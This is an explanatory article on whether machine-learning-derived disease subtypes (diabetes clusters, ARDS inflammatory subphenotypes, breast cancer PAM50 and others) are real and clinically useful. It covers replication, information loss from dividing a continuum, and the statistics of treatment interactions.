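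Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared each group's genes with those of people without diabetes. The best-known risk variant for type 2 diabetes, in a gene called TCF7L2, was more common in the insulin-deficient, obesity-related and age-related groups, with odds ratios of 1.51, 1.38 and 1.41. In the insulin-resistant group the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no association. Of the 77 variants tested, only the TCF7L2 variant still differed significantly between the four groups after correction for multiple testing. A combined genetic score for type 2 diabetes was also not clearly associated with the insulin-resistant group.

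This suggests that insulin resistance can lead to diabetes by a partly separate route. But the finding resembles the height example, because sorting people by a trait also sorts them by the genes that affect it. The TCF7L2 variant is thought to reduce insulin secretion, and patients in the insulin-resistant group tend to have high estimated secretion. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote that they could not yet claim the groups had different causes.

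### How well the diabetes groups recur

In *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* (2023), Misra, Wagner and colleagues counted 22 studies that replicated the four type 2 groups and 12 that replicated the groups' links with outcomes.

One of the largest attempts came from RHAPSODY, a European research project. In *Replication and cross-validation of type 2 diabetes subtypes based on clinical variables* (2021), Slieker, Donnelly and colleagues clustered 15,940 people with type 2 diabetes from the Netherlands, Scotland and Sweden. Few clinics take the measurements needed for the two insulin estimates, so the team replaced those estimates with C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production, and HDL cholesterol. They found five groups instead of four. Three closely matched the original insulin-deficient, insulin-resistant and obesity-related groups, while the age-related group split into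 people with high HDL and people with no extreme values.

The team then assigned the patients in each country to the groups found in the other countries, and checked how many stayed in the matching group:

| Group | Lowest share matched | Highest share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin-deficient | 86% | 97% |
| Insulin-resistant | 36% | 92% |
| Obesity-related | 55% | 93% |
| Mild, high HDL | 73% | 93% |
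| Mild, no extreme values | 41% | 78% |

The insulin-deficient group transferred well between cohorts, but the insulin-resistant group, which has the most interesting genetics and the worst kidney disease, transferred poorly between some of them. The choice of variables may partly explain this. *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) used fasting insulin and glucose in two sets of patients in Dubai. A classifier trained on one set agreed closely with a fresh clustering of the other for both the insulin-deficient and insulin-resistant groups, with adjusted Rand indices above 0.90. For the age-related group, the index was between 0.42 and 0.63.

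In RHAPSODY, insulin-deficient patients came to need insulin at 3.4 times the rate of the others, but this outcome was not fully independent of how the group was defined. Slieker and colleagues counted patients as needing insulin if their HbA1c stayed above a threshold while they took at least two other drugs, and high HbA1c also defined the group.

The count of successful replications is less impressive when you consider the methods. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026), a review of the dispute, cites a survey of 43 replication studies. Only 18 clustered new patients without fixing the number of groups in advance, and only 7 of those 18 found the original four groups. Some of the 18 lacked the insulin estimates, so missing variables may explain a few of the failures.

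Clustering can produce the same categories repeatedly even when the data contain no groups. In *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes*, Aoki and colleagues (2021) simulated patients with realistic correlations between the variables but no groups. K-means still produced the same four types. The correlations came from a trial of people with heart disease who had had diabetes for nearly nine years on average, so they may not hold for newly diagnosed patients. The result greatly weakens the argument that the groups must be real because they keep recurring, though it doesn't prove that there are no groups.

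### Comparing the groups with plain measurements

Dennis and colleagues asked whether the groups would help a doctor more than the measurements behind them. They used ADOPT, a trial that had randomly assigned newly diagnosed patients to metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione and followed them for up to five years. Clustering these patients by the original method produced similar groups. But when they instead assigned each patient to the nearest Swedish centroid, only 58% landed in the matching group.

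The table shows how well each approach predicted patients' outcomes. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. The C-statistic is the share of pairs of patients for which the model correctly predicts which patient develops the disease first, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Outcome | Groups | Plain measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening blood sugar (R²) | 0.08 | 0.09, from age at diagnosis alone |
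| Chronic kidney disease (C-statistic) | 0.58 | 0.90, from initial kidney function alone |
| Response to metformin (R²) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Response to a sulfonylurea (R²) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Response to a thiazolidinedione (R²) | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The model for drug response used sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c, plain measurements that had all gone into the clustering. It didn't use the two insulin estimates.

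A category can seem to predict kidney disease because its members started with worse kidney function. In ADOPT, insulin-resistant patients developed chronic kidney disease at about twice the rate of insulin-deficient patients (hazard ratio 2.05, with wide uncertainty), but the ratio fell to 1.11 after adjustment for initial kidney function. The study counted patients as having kidney disease once their filtration rate was confirmed below 60. At a loss of 2 points a year, a patient who starts at 65 reaches that threshold in two and a half years, while one who starts at 95 takes more than seventeen. The insulin-resistant group started lower, and the time taken to lose 30% of kidney function did not differ between the groups.

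Finally, the team built two rules for choosing a drug, one from the groups and one from the four plain measurements, and applied both to RECORD, a separate trial with 4,057 usable patients. The trial had assigned drugs at random, so some patients happened to receive a drug that a given rule would have recommended. Under the group rule, these patients' HbA1c was 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years than that of patients who received a worse drug. Under the measurement rule, the difference was 3.9 mmol/mol, about twice as large, though both benefits are modest.

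### What dividing a continuum discards

We would expect these results if diabetes patients vary continuously. Suppose patients' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the ten-year risk of kidney disease rises steadily with the score, from 5% to 35%. A hospital divides the patients at 50 and estimates each patient's risk as the average for their half.

| Patient's score | Actual risk | Risk assigned by group |
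|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 49 | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| 51 | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| 90 | 32.0% | 27.5% |

As with the depression biotypes, nearly identical patients on either side of the border receive very different forecasts. The patients at 51 and 90 receive the same forecast despite very different risks. Splitting the scores in two discards a quarter of the variation in risk. If the scores followed a bell curve, the split would discard 36%, and a study using the halves would need about 57% more patients to detect a weak relationship than one using the scores.

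Dividing a score into more groups discards less of its variation. If the score is evenly spread, $k$ equal groups discard $1/k^2$ of the variation, so four groups lose about 6%. But diabetes patients vary along several dimensions, and four groups can't divide every dimension finely.

Mori and colleagues give an example of two women aged 58 with the same HbA1c and the same insulin estimates. The one with a BMI of 30.0 falls into the age-related group, while the one with a BMI of 30.5 falls into the obesity-related group. Patients near a border can also change groups over time, and in a German study almost a quarter did so within five years of diagnosis. Some of this is unavoidable because treatment is meant to change weight and HbA1c.

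A hospital could reduce the problem by reporting how well each patient fits each group. Mori and colleagues describe a certainty score that runs from 0, when a patient could equally well belong to any group, to 1, when the patient clearly belongs to one. The median among 859 German patients was only 0.13. If most patients fit their groups this loosely, a doctor would have to look at the probabilities for each group, and the original measurements would be simpler to use.

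### The reply from the groups' defenders

Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop (2019) made three objections to Dennis and colleagues in a letter, *Clusters provide a better holistic view of type 2 diabetes*. They said the drug trials had excluded the patients who mattered most, since the same entry criteria would have removed 90% of the insulin-deficient patients and half of the insulin-resistant ones from their own cohort. They also warned against overinterpreting the adjusted kidney result, because the follow-up was short and the patients' kidney function was declining slowly. Finally, they argued that the groups offer insight into how diabetes develops, which a model built to predict HbA1c does not.

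The objection about excluded patients is a good one, because a trial that turns away people with damaged kidneys is poorly suited to finding a subtype that damages kidneys. The adjustment for initial kidney function may also have overcorrected, if insulin resistance harms the kidneys for years before anyone diagnoses diabetes. This can't be settled with the original Swedish data, because nobody tested the patients' kidneys at diagnosis and some may already have had kidney disease.

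The exclusions explain the other results less well, because the plain measurements came from the same restricted set of patients and still predicted drug response better. Aoki and colleagues also found no advantage for the groups in their trial. A standard kidney classification predicted kidney outcomes better than the groups did (0.62 against 0.54), and a heart risk score did about as well as the groups (0.57 against 0.56).

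Dennis and colleagues replied that they had tested only clinical usefulness and agreed that their models don't readily explain the disease. They saw a role for both approaches.

Both sides have continued along these lines. Asplund, Thangam and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidities and mortality in subgroups of adults with diabetes*, followed Swedish patients for up to 14 years. According to Lund University, where Ahlqvist works, the study included new participants and the earlier results held. The university said the team had only started to analyse how patients in each group fare on different drugs. Dennis and others built a model that uses nine routine measurements to choose among five classes of drug. The one trial designed around the subtypes found no difference in drug response between the two groups it compared.

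Mori and colleagues, who include Dennis, conclude that the groups are better suited to studying how diabetes arises and that prediction models are better suited to choosing treatment. That seems right on the present evidence, though the groups' value for studying causes also needs proof. *Multi-omics subgroups associated with glycaemic deterioration in type 2 diabetes* grouped patients by molecular measurements, and the overlap between one of its groups and the insulin-resistant group was statistically significant but small. If both methods had found the same underlying disease, their groups should have overlapped more.

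### When a category is still worth having

A category loses no information when patients fall into separate groups, as in neonatal diabetes. It can also be useful when risk or drug response changes abruptly at some point on a scale, because its boundary then marks where the decision changes.

A name can be convenient even when patients lie on a smooth continuum. A doctor who hears "insulin-resistant" can think of kidney disease, fatty liver and a set of possible drugs all at once, whereas a prediction model usually covers one outcome. This is the best practical argument for the diabetes groups, but it holds only for patients near the centre of a group, so anyone who uses the label should also know how well the patient fits it.

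Categories also help researchers notice traits worth measuring. Mori and colleagues cite a study in which insulin-resistant patients had more liver fat than patients in other groups, and this fat was associated with higher cardiovascular risk. Researchers can follow up by measuring liver fat directly, and may eventually no longer need the category.

### Disease axes in sepsis

If dividing patients discards information, researchers can describe them by their position on a few continuous scales instead. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues tried this for sepsis, using the term "disease axes". They found the axes by principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most between patients:

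$$\max_{w}\ \mathrm{Var}(w^\top x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert=1.$$

$x$ holds a patient's rescaled measurements and $w$ holds the weights. The first axis might give large weights to lactate, creatinine and low blood pressure, so that a high score means widespread organ failure. The second axis is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

Zhang and colleagues compared the axes with clusters in more than 60,000 patients from six cohorts. Clusters matched only modestly between cohorts, whereas the axes had similar weights in all of them. This is consistent with the poor agreement between the sepsis groups in Pennsylvania and Europe. When patients vary continuously, data from two hospitals can have the same main axes of variation, yet clustering can still divide the patients at different points.

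If the cloud is equally wide in two directions, different pairs of axes fit it equally well, so the axes can rotate from hospital to hospital, just as cluster borders shift. Even a stable axis may reflect only how ill people are, so it needs the same external evidence as a group, such as a link with a particular mechanism or drug response among equally sick patients.

### Genetic checks in heart failure, liver disease and autism

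In *Identifying subtypes of heart failure with machine learning* (2022), Banerjee, Chen and colleagues planned three kinds of check from the start. They applied four clustering methods to the records of about 313,000 people with new heart failure from two British databases and settled on five subtypes: early-onset, late-onset, metabolic, cardiometabolic, and one related to atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder.

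The external check tested how well a model from each database could identify the subtypes in the other. The C-statistics ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, which is good, although a model can also learn to recognise an arbitrary slice of a continuum. The prognostic check compared deaths within a year, which ranged from 11% in the metabolic subtype to 61% in the subtype related to atrial fibrillation. Some difference was inevitable because two of the subtypes are defined largely by age.

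The genetic check used 9,573 patients from UK Biobank, a large research database. The subtype related to atrial fibrillation was associated with inherited risk for related traits. But people with a high genetic risk of atrial fibrillation are more likely to have it, and the clustering put patients in that subtype because they had it. The association confirms that the records are accurate enough to be useful, but it would probably have appeared even if heart failure had no subtypes. A genetic difference unrelated to any of the 87 variables used in the clustering would be much better evidence for the subtypes.

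Fatty liver disease raises the same difficulty. *Novel subtypes of metabolic associated steatotic liver disease linked to clinical outcomes* describes five groups that k-means found using seven measurements. Patients in the "hepatotoxic" group developed severe liver disease at 13.9 times the rate of a reference group. One of the seven measurements was AST, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, so the clustering may mainly have picked out people whose livers were already damaged.

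In September 2026 the Mayo Clinic announced another five subtypes of the disease. *5 subtypes of common liver disease discovered* (Murphy, 2026) links some to obesity and diabetes and others to inherited genes, and reports that the genetic ones progress faster even in some patients without the usual metabolic risks. A simple difference in severity would not easily explain that pattern. But the researchers analysed clinical and genomic data together, so the genetic differences are not external evidence for the subtypes. These subtypes also divide patients differently from the earlier five, and *Beyond Fat*, a review, suggests at least two main subtypes, one specific to the liver and one linked to the heart and metabolism. It would help to sort the same patients by all three schemes and see which best predicts liver failure.

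The genetic evidence for subtypes of autism is more persuasive. In 2025 Litman and colleagues sorted more than 5,000 autistic children into four classes, using over 230 parent-reported traits such as repetitive behaviour, anxiety and the age at which the child first walked. They used a mixture model, which is similar to latent class analysis, and the classes reappeared in a second, smaller cohort. About 37% of the children had marked social and behavioural difficulties without developmental delay, 34% had milder difficulties, 19% had developmental delay with few psychiatric problems, and 10% had severe difficulties of every kind.

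The team used no genetic data to form the classes. Children in the most severely affected class carried the most damaging new mutations, meaning ones that neither parent had. Severity alone could explain that result. But children in the class with developmental delay and few psychiatric problems were more likely than the most severely affected children to carry rare inherited variants, although both classes had delays. In the class without delays, where children tended to be diagnosed later, the affected genes mostly become active after birth.

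A single scale of severity would not easily explain why the classes differ in both mutation type and the timing of gene activity. But the findings describe averages, and most children in any class have no known causal mutation, so a genetic test couldn't tell a family which class their child belongs to. Several continuous dimensions, each with its own genes, could produce the same pattern, and the team did not present four as the final number of classes.

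### Why the breast cancer subtypes reached the clinic

The breast cancer subtypes also began with clustering. In 2000 Perou and colleagues measured the activity of about 8,000 genes in 65 tissue samples from 42 people. They had sampled 20 of the tumours twice, before and after chemotherapy, and used these pairs to pick about 500 genes whose activity differed a lot between tumours but little between two samples of the same tumour. This filtered out much of the noise without using survival data.

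Hierarchical clustering separated breast tumours that resemble the cells lining the milk ducts from "basal-like" tumours. Most tumours in the first group respond to oestrogen, unlike most basal-like tumours. Another group had high activity of the growth gene HER2. Later work split the first group in two and found that patients' survival differed between the subtypes.

The subtypes reached clinical tests largely because they matched mechanisms that doctors could already measure and treat. Pathologists could stain a tumour for the oestrogen receptor, and tamoxifen blocks that receptor. Many HER2 tumours carry extra copies of the HER2 gene, which is a fairly distinct event. Doctors were already using trastuzumab, an antibody against the HER2 protein. The clustering had used neither the stains nor the drugs, so the match was strong external evidence for the subtypes. But clustering deserves only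 part of the credit, because doctors could have found many of these patients without it.

Researchers also turned the clusters into a test that any suitable laboratory could run. In 2009 Parker and colleagues published PAM50, which uses 50 genes and fixed centroids to classify a single new tumour without clustering patients again. The test added information about the risk of recurrence beyond standard measures such as tumour size.

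The subtypes can be useful even though the ERICA analyses did not find four stable groups in any of three breast cancer datasets, because the evidence for them comes mainly from receptors, drugs and recurrence. That evidence is uneven, and the border between the two subtypes of oestrogen-responsive tumour is uncertain because they differ largely in how fast their cells divide, which varies continuously. Prosigna, a commercial test based on PAM50, gives doctors a risk score from 0 to 100, so they don't have to rely on the subtype alone.

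## Testing whether a category improves treatment

Tamoxifen helps patients whose breast tumours have the oestrogen receptor and does little for the rest, so doctors have a reason to test for the receptor. Few subtypes found by machine learning have evidence of this kind. Most studies show only that patients in one group do worse than those in another, and doctors can't decide whom to treat from that alone.

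A category is prognostic if its members have different outcomes from other patients, and predictive if they respond differently to a treatment. The table gives death rates for two groups of patients with a hypothetical illness.

| | Usual care | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 15% | 24% |
| Group B | 40% | 35% | 30% |

The groups are prognostic, because patients in group B are twice as likely to die under usual care. They are not predictive for drug X, which lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points in both groups, so a doctor could prescribe it without knowing a patient's group. They are predictive for drug Y, which lowers the death rate by 10 points in group B and raises it by 4 in group A. A trial with equal numbers from each group would find that drug Y lowers the death rate by 3 points on average, and doctors who prescribed it to everyone because of that average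 would increase deaths in group A.

The interaction is the treatment effect in one group minus the effect in the other:

$$I=(p_{B,\text{drug}}-p_{B,\text{usual}})-(p_{A,\text{drug}}-p_{A,\text{usual}}).$$

For drug Y it is (30 − 40) − (24 − 20), or −14 points. For drug X it is zero.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the treatment's effect. Suppose another drug prevents a quarter of deaths in both groups, lowering the death rate from 20% to 15% in group A and from 40% to 30% in group B. The relative reduction is the same, but the absolute reduction is twice as large in group B. Almost any prognostic category will look predictive on the absolute scale. The difference can still matter to a doctor, because a drug with serious side effects may be worth giving only to patients at high risk. But an ordinary risk score would identify those patients just as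 well. A treatment that helps one group and harms the other is more persuasive evidence for a subtype, because the interaction appears on both scales.

### Why interactions are hard to detect

Suppose a trial has $N$ patients, half of them on the drug, and an outcome with standard deviation $\sigma$. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from $N/2$ patients, so its variance is

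$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

If the patients fall into two equal groups, the estimate of the effect within each group uses half as many patients and has a variance of $8\sigma^2/N$. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, so its variance is the sum of their variances, $16\sigma^2/N$. That is four times the variance of the overall effect, so a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an interaction as large as the overall effect, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large. Unequal groups increase these numbers further. For example, when one group contains 30% of the patients, the factor of four becomes nearly five.

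Many researchers recruit just enough people for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall treatment effect they hope for. Such a trial has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size, meaning a difference in treatment effect between two equally sized groups. Failing to find an interaction is therefore weak evidence that the groups respond alike. Interactions that reach statistical significance in small trials also tend to be exaggerated, because only large estimates can pass the threshold.

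Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by testing the drug separately in each group, but only the test of the interaction compares the two effects. If they get p = 0.03 in one group and p = 0.40 in the other, the drug seems to work only in the first, even though the two effects may be nearly the same size.

### What happens when patients get the wrong label

Wrong labels make the visible interaction smaller. Suppose a blood test sorts patients before they receive drug Y. Of the patients it labels B, 80% really belong to group B, a proportion called the positive predictive value (PPV). Of those it labels A, 90% really belong to group A, which is the negative predictive value (NPV). The effect among patients labelled B is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 4, or −7.2 points. Among patients labelled A it is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10), or 2.6 points. The trial would therefore show an interaction of −9.8 points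 instead of −14. In general,

$$I_{\text{visible}}=I_{\text{true}}\times(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1).$$

The multiplier here is 0.7. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so these labelling errors roughly double the number needed. The formula assumes that mislabelled patients respond like others in their true group. The multiplier can also differ between hospitals, because a test's predictive values depend on how common each group is.

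Wrong labels may also harm patients. The LIVE trial tested whether it helped to choose ventilator settings for patients with severe lung failure according to whether the damage was confined to certain regions or spread through the lungs, and found no overall benefit. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Azzam, Khattab and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of patients died when doctors misread localised damage as widespread and used high pressure, compared with about 30% when the settings matched the damage. The wrong settings may not account for the whole gap, because the errors were not randomised and the patients whose scans were hardest to read may have been sicker to begin with.

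### Two subtypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome

The LIVE patients had acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and the blood gets too little oxygen. Pneumonia, sepsis and major injuries can all cause it. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin* (Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues, 2018) puts the death rate at 30–40% and notes that dozens of promising drugs have failed in trials.

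In 2014, a team led by Carolyn Calfee looked for subtypes that might explain these failures. The team applied latent class analysis to data from 473 patients in the ARMA trial and, separately, 549 patients in the later ALVEOLI trial. The models used clinical measurements and levels of eight blood proteins, all taken before treatment was assigned, but no information about outcomes.

Each analysis produced two groups. The smaller one, with 33% of patients in ARMA and 26% in ALVEOLI, had much higher levels of inflammatory proteins, lower blood pressure and more acidic blood. Researchers now call this group hyperinflammatory and the larger one hypoinflammatory. Within 90 days, 44% of hyperinflammatory patients in ARMA had died, compared with 23% of the others. In ALVEOLI the figures were 51% and 19%. These death rates show only that the subtypes are prognostic.

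The ALVEOLI trial also allowed a test of whether the subtypes are predictive. A ventilator can keep some pressure in the lungs at the end of each breath to stop the air sacs from collapsing, and the trial randomly assigned patients to a lower or higher level of this pressure. It found no overall benefit from either level. The table shows deaths by subtype in this trial and in a later trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that also reduces inflammation.

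| | Hypoinflammatory | Hyperinflammatory |
|---|---|---|
| ALVEOLI, lower pressure (90 days) | 16% (33 of 202) | 51% (36 of 71) |
| ALVEOLI, higher pressure (90 days) | 24% (48 of 202) | 42% (31 of 74) |
| HARP-2, placebo (28 days) | 17% (30 of 175) | 45% (46 of 102) |
| HARP-2, simvastatin (28 days) | 16% (29 of 178) | 32% (27 of 84) |

Higher pressure was associated with more deaths among hypoinflammatory patients and fewer among hyperinflammatory ones, an interaction of −16 percentage points. The evidence for this interaction is weak. The team reported p = 0.049 from a model that compares odds, but comparing death rates in percentage points, using the same counts, gives p = 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −34 to +2. The evidence was stronger for interactions affecting ventilator-free days (p = 0.018) and days free of organ failure (p = 0.003). A standard severity score showed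 no interaction with pressure, which suggests that the subtypes capture more than how ill patients are. The team treated the result as a hypothesis and made no recommendation for care.

Labelling errors probably did not hide much of the effect. The model gave ALVEOLI patients an average probability of belonging to their assigned group of 0.97 in one group and 0.94 in the other. If those probabilities are accurate, the multiplier is 0.91. However, they depend on there really being two groups.

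### The same trials analysed in other ways

Studies that grouped the ALVEOLI patients in other ways have found different effects of pressure. *Identification of distinct clinical phenotypes of acute respiratory distress syndrome* divided them into three groups and found no effect on deaths in any group, though the effect on days free of a ventilator did differ between groups.

*Longitudinal phenotypes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* also used three groups and found a strong interaction between group and treatment for deaths (p = 0.0016). In one group, 24% of patients died on lower pressure and 54% on higher pressure. But that group had 55 patients on lower pressure and only 24 on higher pressure. Random assignment would split 79 patients that unevenly less than once in a thousand times. The treatment may therefore have affected who was placed in the group, for instance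 through measurements taken after the ventilator settings had changed. If so, the comparison within the group is no longer randomised.

Calfee's group and its collaborators also examined a trial that compared restricted with generous intravenous fluids, and again reported that the subtypes responded differently. According to the review *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, hypoinflammatory patients died less often on generous fluids (18%, versus 26% on restricted fluids), while hyperinflammatory patients died less often on restricted fluids (40%, versus 50% on generous fluids). Another review, *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS*, reports the opposite pattern.

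The trial's overall result supports the second version. By day 60, 25.5% of patients on restricted fluids had died, compared with 28.4% of those on generous fluids. If about 70% of patients were hypoinflammatory, the death rates in the first version would average 30% for restricted fluids and 28% for generous ones, the reverse of the trial's result. The first version probably swapped the two treatments. If so, a doctor who relied on that review would give patients of each subtype the worse treatment.

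### Simvastatin and rosuvastatin

The HARP-2 trial compared simvastatin with a placebo in 540 patients in Britain and Ireland and found no overall benefit. Calfee and her co-authors applied latent class analysis to data from 539 of them. They again found two groups, although they used only 14 variables instead of about 35. The hyperinflammatory group contained 35% of the patients.

The paper reports that survival differed between the four combinations of subtype and treatment (p < 0.0001), but this result does not by itself show that simvastatin had an effect. Hyperinflammatory patients were much more likely to die whichever treatment they received, so the test would have given a tiny p-value even if simvastatin did nothing.

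The comparison within the hyperinflammatory group is more relevant. Survival was better on simvastatin (p = 0.008) in a test that accounts for when patients died. Comparing only the proportions dead at 28 days, 32% with simvastatin and 45% without it, gives p = 0.07. The interaction was −12 percentage points (95% confidence interval −28 to +4), which Calfee and colleagues report was not significant (p = 0.14). The data are therefore compatible with simvastatin helping only hyperinflammatory patients, or with it having the same small effect, or none, in everyone.

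*Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes* repeated the test with data from SAILS, a trial of rosuvastatin in patients whose ARDS came from an infection. Rosuvastatin and simvastatin are both statins, so this was the closest thing to a replication. The paper found no difference in treatment effect between the subtypes, and *Effect of total cholesterol and statin therapy on mortality in ARDS patients* confirms that hyperinflammatory patients did not benefit.

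According to *Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, a 2025 review, the SAILS investigators suggested that the two drugs might behave differently in the body because simvastatin dissolves in fat and rosuvastatin in water. That is possible, but nobody proposed it until the results disagreed. The simpler explanation is that the simvastatin result was partly or wholly due to chance. Only a new trial of simvastatin can show which explanation is right.

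### The case against the subtypes

*ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials* (Villar, Szakmany and colleagues, 2025) argues that doctors should not use the subtypes and that the original finding may be a false positive. Some of its objections are much stronger than others.

Villar and colleagues object that researchers took blood samples up to 72 hours after patients met the criteria for ARDS, by which time early treatment could already have changed the results. In the 2014 analysis, all the samples came from the first 36 hours, but the subtypes change over time. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes* (Shao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hyperinflammatory subtype is more common early in the illness and that some patients later leave it, with better survival. A label may be out of date by the time a drug takes effect. Outdated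 labels would tend to hide a real interaction between subtype and treatment rather than create a false one, because late sampling affects both arms of a randomised trial equally. Villar and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the data came from before or after randomisation, but the 2014 and simvastatin analyses both state that the data came from before.

Another objection is that more than 70% of the patients had sepsis or pneumonia, so the subtypes may reflect the body's response to infection rather than two kinds of ARDS. Other evidence supports this. Shao and colleagues note that the same subtypes occur in ventilated patients without ARDS. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Petrick, Mirus and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that grouped patients by proteins in lung fluid. The study also found a more inflamed group and a less inflamed one, but these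 did not match the groups found in blood.

The subtypes are therefore poor candidates for endotypes of lung injury. They could still guide treatment, since a drug that reduces inflammation throughout the body might help inflamed patients whatever their diagnosis. If it did, it would make more sense for trials to select patients by inflammation than by ARDS diagnosis.

Villar and colleagues also find it unclear why there should be two subtypes and not three or more. The 2014 team chose two because, in both trials, two groups fit the data significantly better than one (p = 0.036 and 0.016), but three did not fit significantly better than two (p = 0.59 and 0.58). A third group would also have had 46 members in ARMA and only 4 in ALVEOLI. However, the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, kept improving up to five groups, the most the team tried. Choosing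 two was a reasonable judgement, but Zhang (2018) also used latent class analysis and settled on three, in *Identification of three classes of acute respiratory distress syndrome*.

Even if two groups fit the data better than one, there may be no gap between them, because the long upper tails common in blood tests can also make two groups fit better.

Researchers have validated the subtypes in external cohorts. They have clustered the patients of at least five randomised trials from scratch and found two similar groups each time. Sinha, Delucchi and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts*, found the same groups in patients outside trials, who are usually more varied. Sinha, Neyton and colleagues, in *Molecular Phenotypes of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome in the ROSE Trial*, found that the groups also differed in gene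 activity in another trial. The evidence for these subtypes is far better than that for the four sepsis groups.

However, many of these studies share authors, and different studies can repeatedly divide a continuum in the same place. Petrick and colleagues report that when one team applied latent class analysis and a clustering method to the same patients, each method produced two groups that differed in mortality, but the two sets only partly overlapped. One method could classify a patient near the border as hyperinflammatory when the other did not.

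No prospective trial has shown any benefit from treating patients by subtype, and this is the most important objection. Every treatment result so far comes from reanalysing a finished trial. In October 2026, Shao and colleagues concluded that doctors still need randomised trials before they use the subtypes to choose drugs.

Villar and colleagues prefer to classify patients by how well their lungs take up oxygen after 24 hours of standard care. In 300 patients, their four categories had hospital death rates of 23%, 32%, 44% and 60%, and the pattern held in another country. Those rates are only prognostic evidence, but any hospital can measure oxygen uptake, and the scheme uses a cut-off below which patients have been shown to survive better when doctors turn them face down.

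### PANTHER

A trial called PANTHER is now testing the subtypes prospectively. It enrolled its first patient in Britain on 20 November 2025, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025). In September 2026 it was still recruiting towards a target of 1,563 patients, and it should finish in May 2029.

Staff determine each patient's subtype from a blood sample, then randomly assign the patient to simvastatin, baricitinib (another drug that reduces inflammation) or usual care. The main outcome combines survival with the number of days, out of the first 28, that a patient needs no support for breathing or circulation.

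Because each subtype has its own usual-care group, the trial can compare a drug's effect in the two subtypes. If simvastatin helps only hyperinflammatory patients, the subtypes are predictive for simvastatin. If it helps both equally, doctors can use it without the blood test. Randomising both subtypes is the best way to find out whether the HARP-2 result was due to chance. Villar and colleagues consider simvastatin a questionable choice until researchers define the subtype better, but waiting for a better definition would not answer that question.

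PANTHER may still be too small to show from deaths alone whether a treatment's effect depends on the patient's category. If 30% of its patients are hyperinflammatory, the treatments get equal numbers of patients, and simvastatin's effects are exactly those seen in HARP-2, the trial would have only about a 50% chance of finding a significant interaction for deaths. The combined outcome should raise that chance because it also uses information from patients who survive.

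An American trial has the same name and design. The University of California, San Francisco's listing, *Precision Medicine Adaptive Network Platform Trial in Hypoxemic Acute Respiratory Failure*, gives the University of Colorado Denver as sponsor and an expected enrollment of 300 patients. According to the listing, doctors and patients will know which drug a patient receives but not the patient's subtype, which should keep the label from influencing other care. In August 2026 the trial was not yet accepting patients, and Tundra Space, a website that republishes registry records, gives September 2026 as the planned start.

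In November 2026, UCSF's *Could These Drugs Improve Survival for a Lethal Breathing Disorder?* (2026) announced the launch of a precision medicine trial of targeted treatments for ARDS. This is probably the American PANTHER trial, given the timing, the description and UCSF's involvement, but the announcement's summary doesn't name it. Neither the British nor the American trial has reported results.

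### What ImmunoSep adds

The ImmunoSep trial, published in 2025, tested treatments matched to immune state in 276 critically ill patients with sepsis. Its investigators defined the groups themselves instead of using clustering. They classified patients as having an overactive immune response if they had very high ferritin, a blood protein that rises sharply in severe inflammation. They classified patients without high ferritin as having a suppressed response if their immune cells carried too little of a surface molecule called HLA-DR. Patients in the first group received either anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal, or a placebo. Those in the second received either interferon gamma, which stimulates immune cells, or a placebo.

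Organ function improved in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of controls. If that difference is accurate, about one in six treated patients improved because of the treatment. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to expect that they would. For example, if 40% of controls died, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the treatment lowered the death rate by about 16 percentage points.

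ImmunoSep is the best evidence so far that doctors can measure the immune state of very ill patients, choose a drug accordingly and improve their condition. It doesn't show that the sorting was necessary. No patient with high ferritin received interferon gamma, and no patient with low HLA-DR received anakinra, so the trial could not compare either drug's effect across the two groups. Anakinra might have helped some of the patients with low HLA-DR too. Randomly assigning patients in both groups to either drug would answer the question, but few doctors would agree to give interferon gamma, which stimulates the immune system, to patients whose immune systems already seem dangerously overactive. A more acceptable trial could compare anakinra with a placebo in patients with a wide range of ferritin levels and test whether its benefit grows as ferritin rises.

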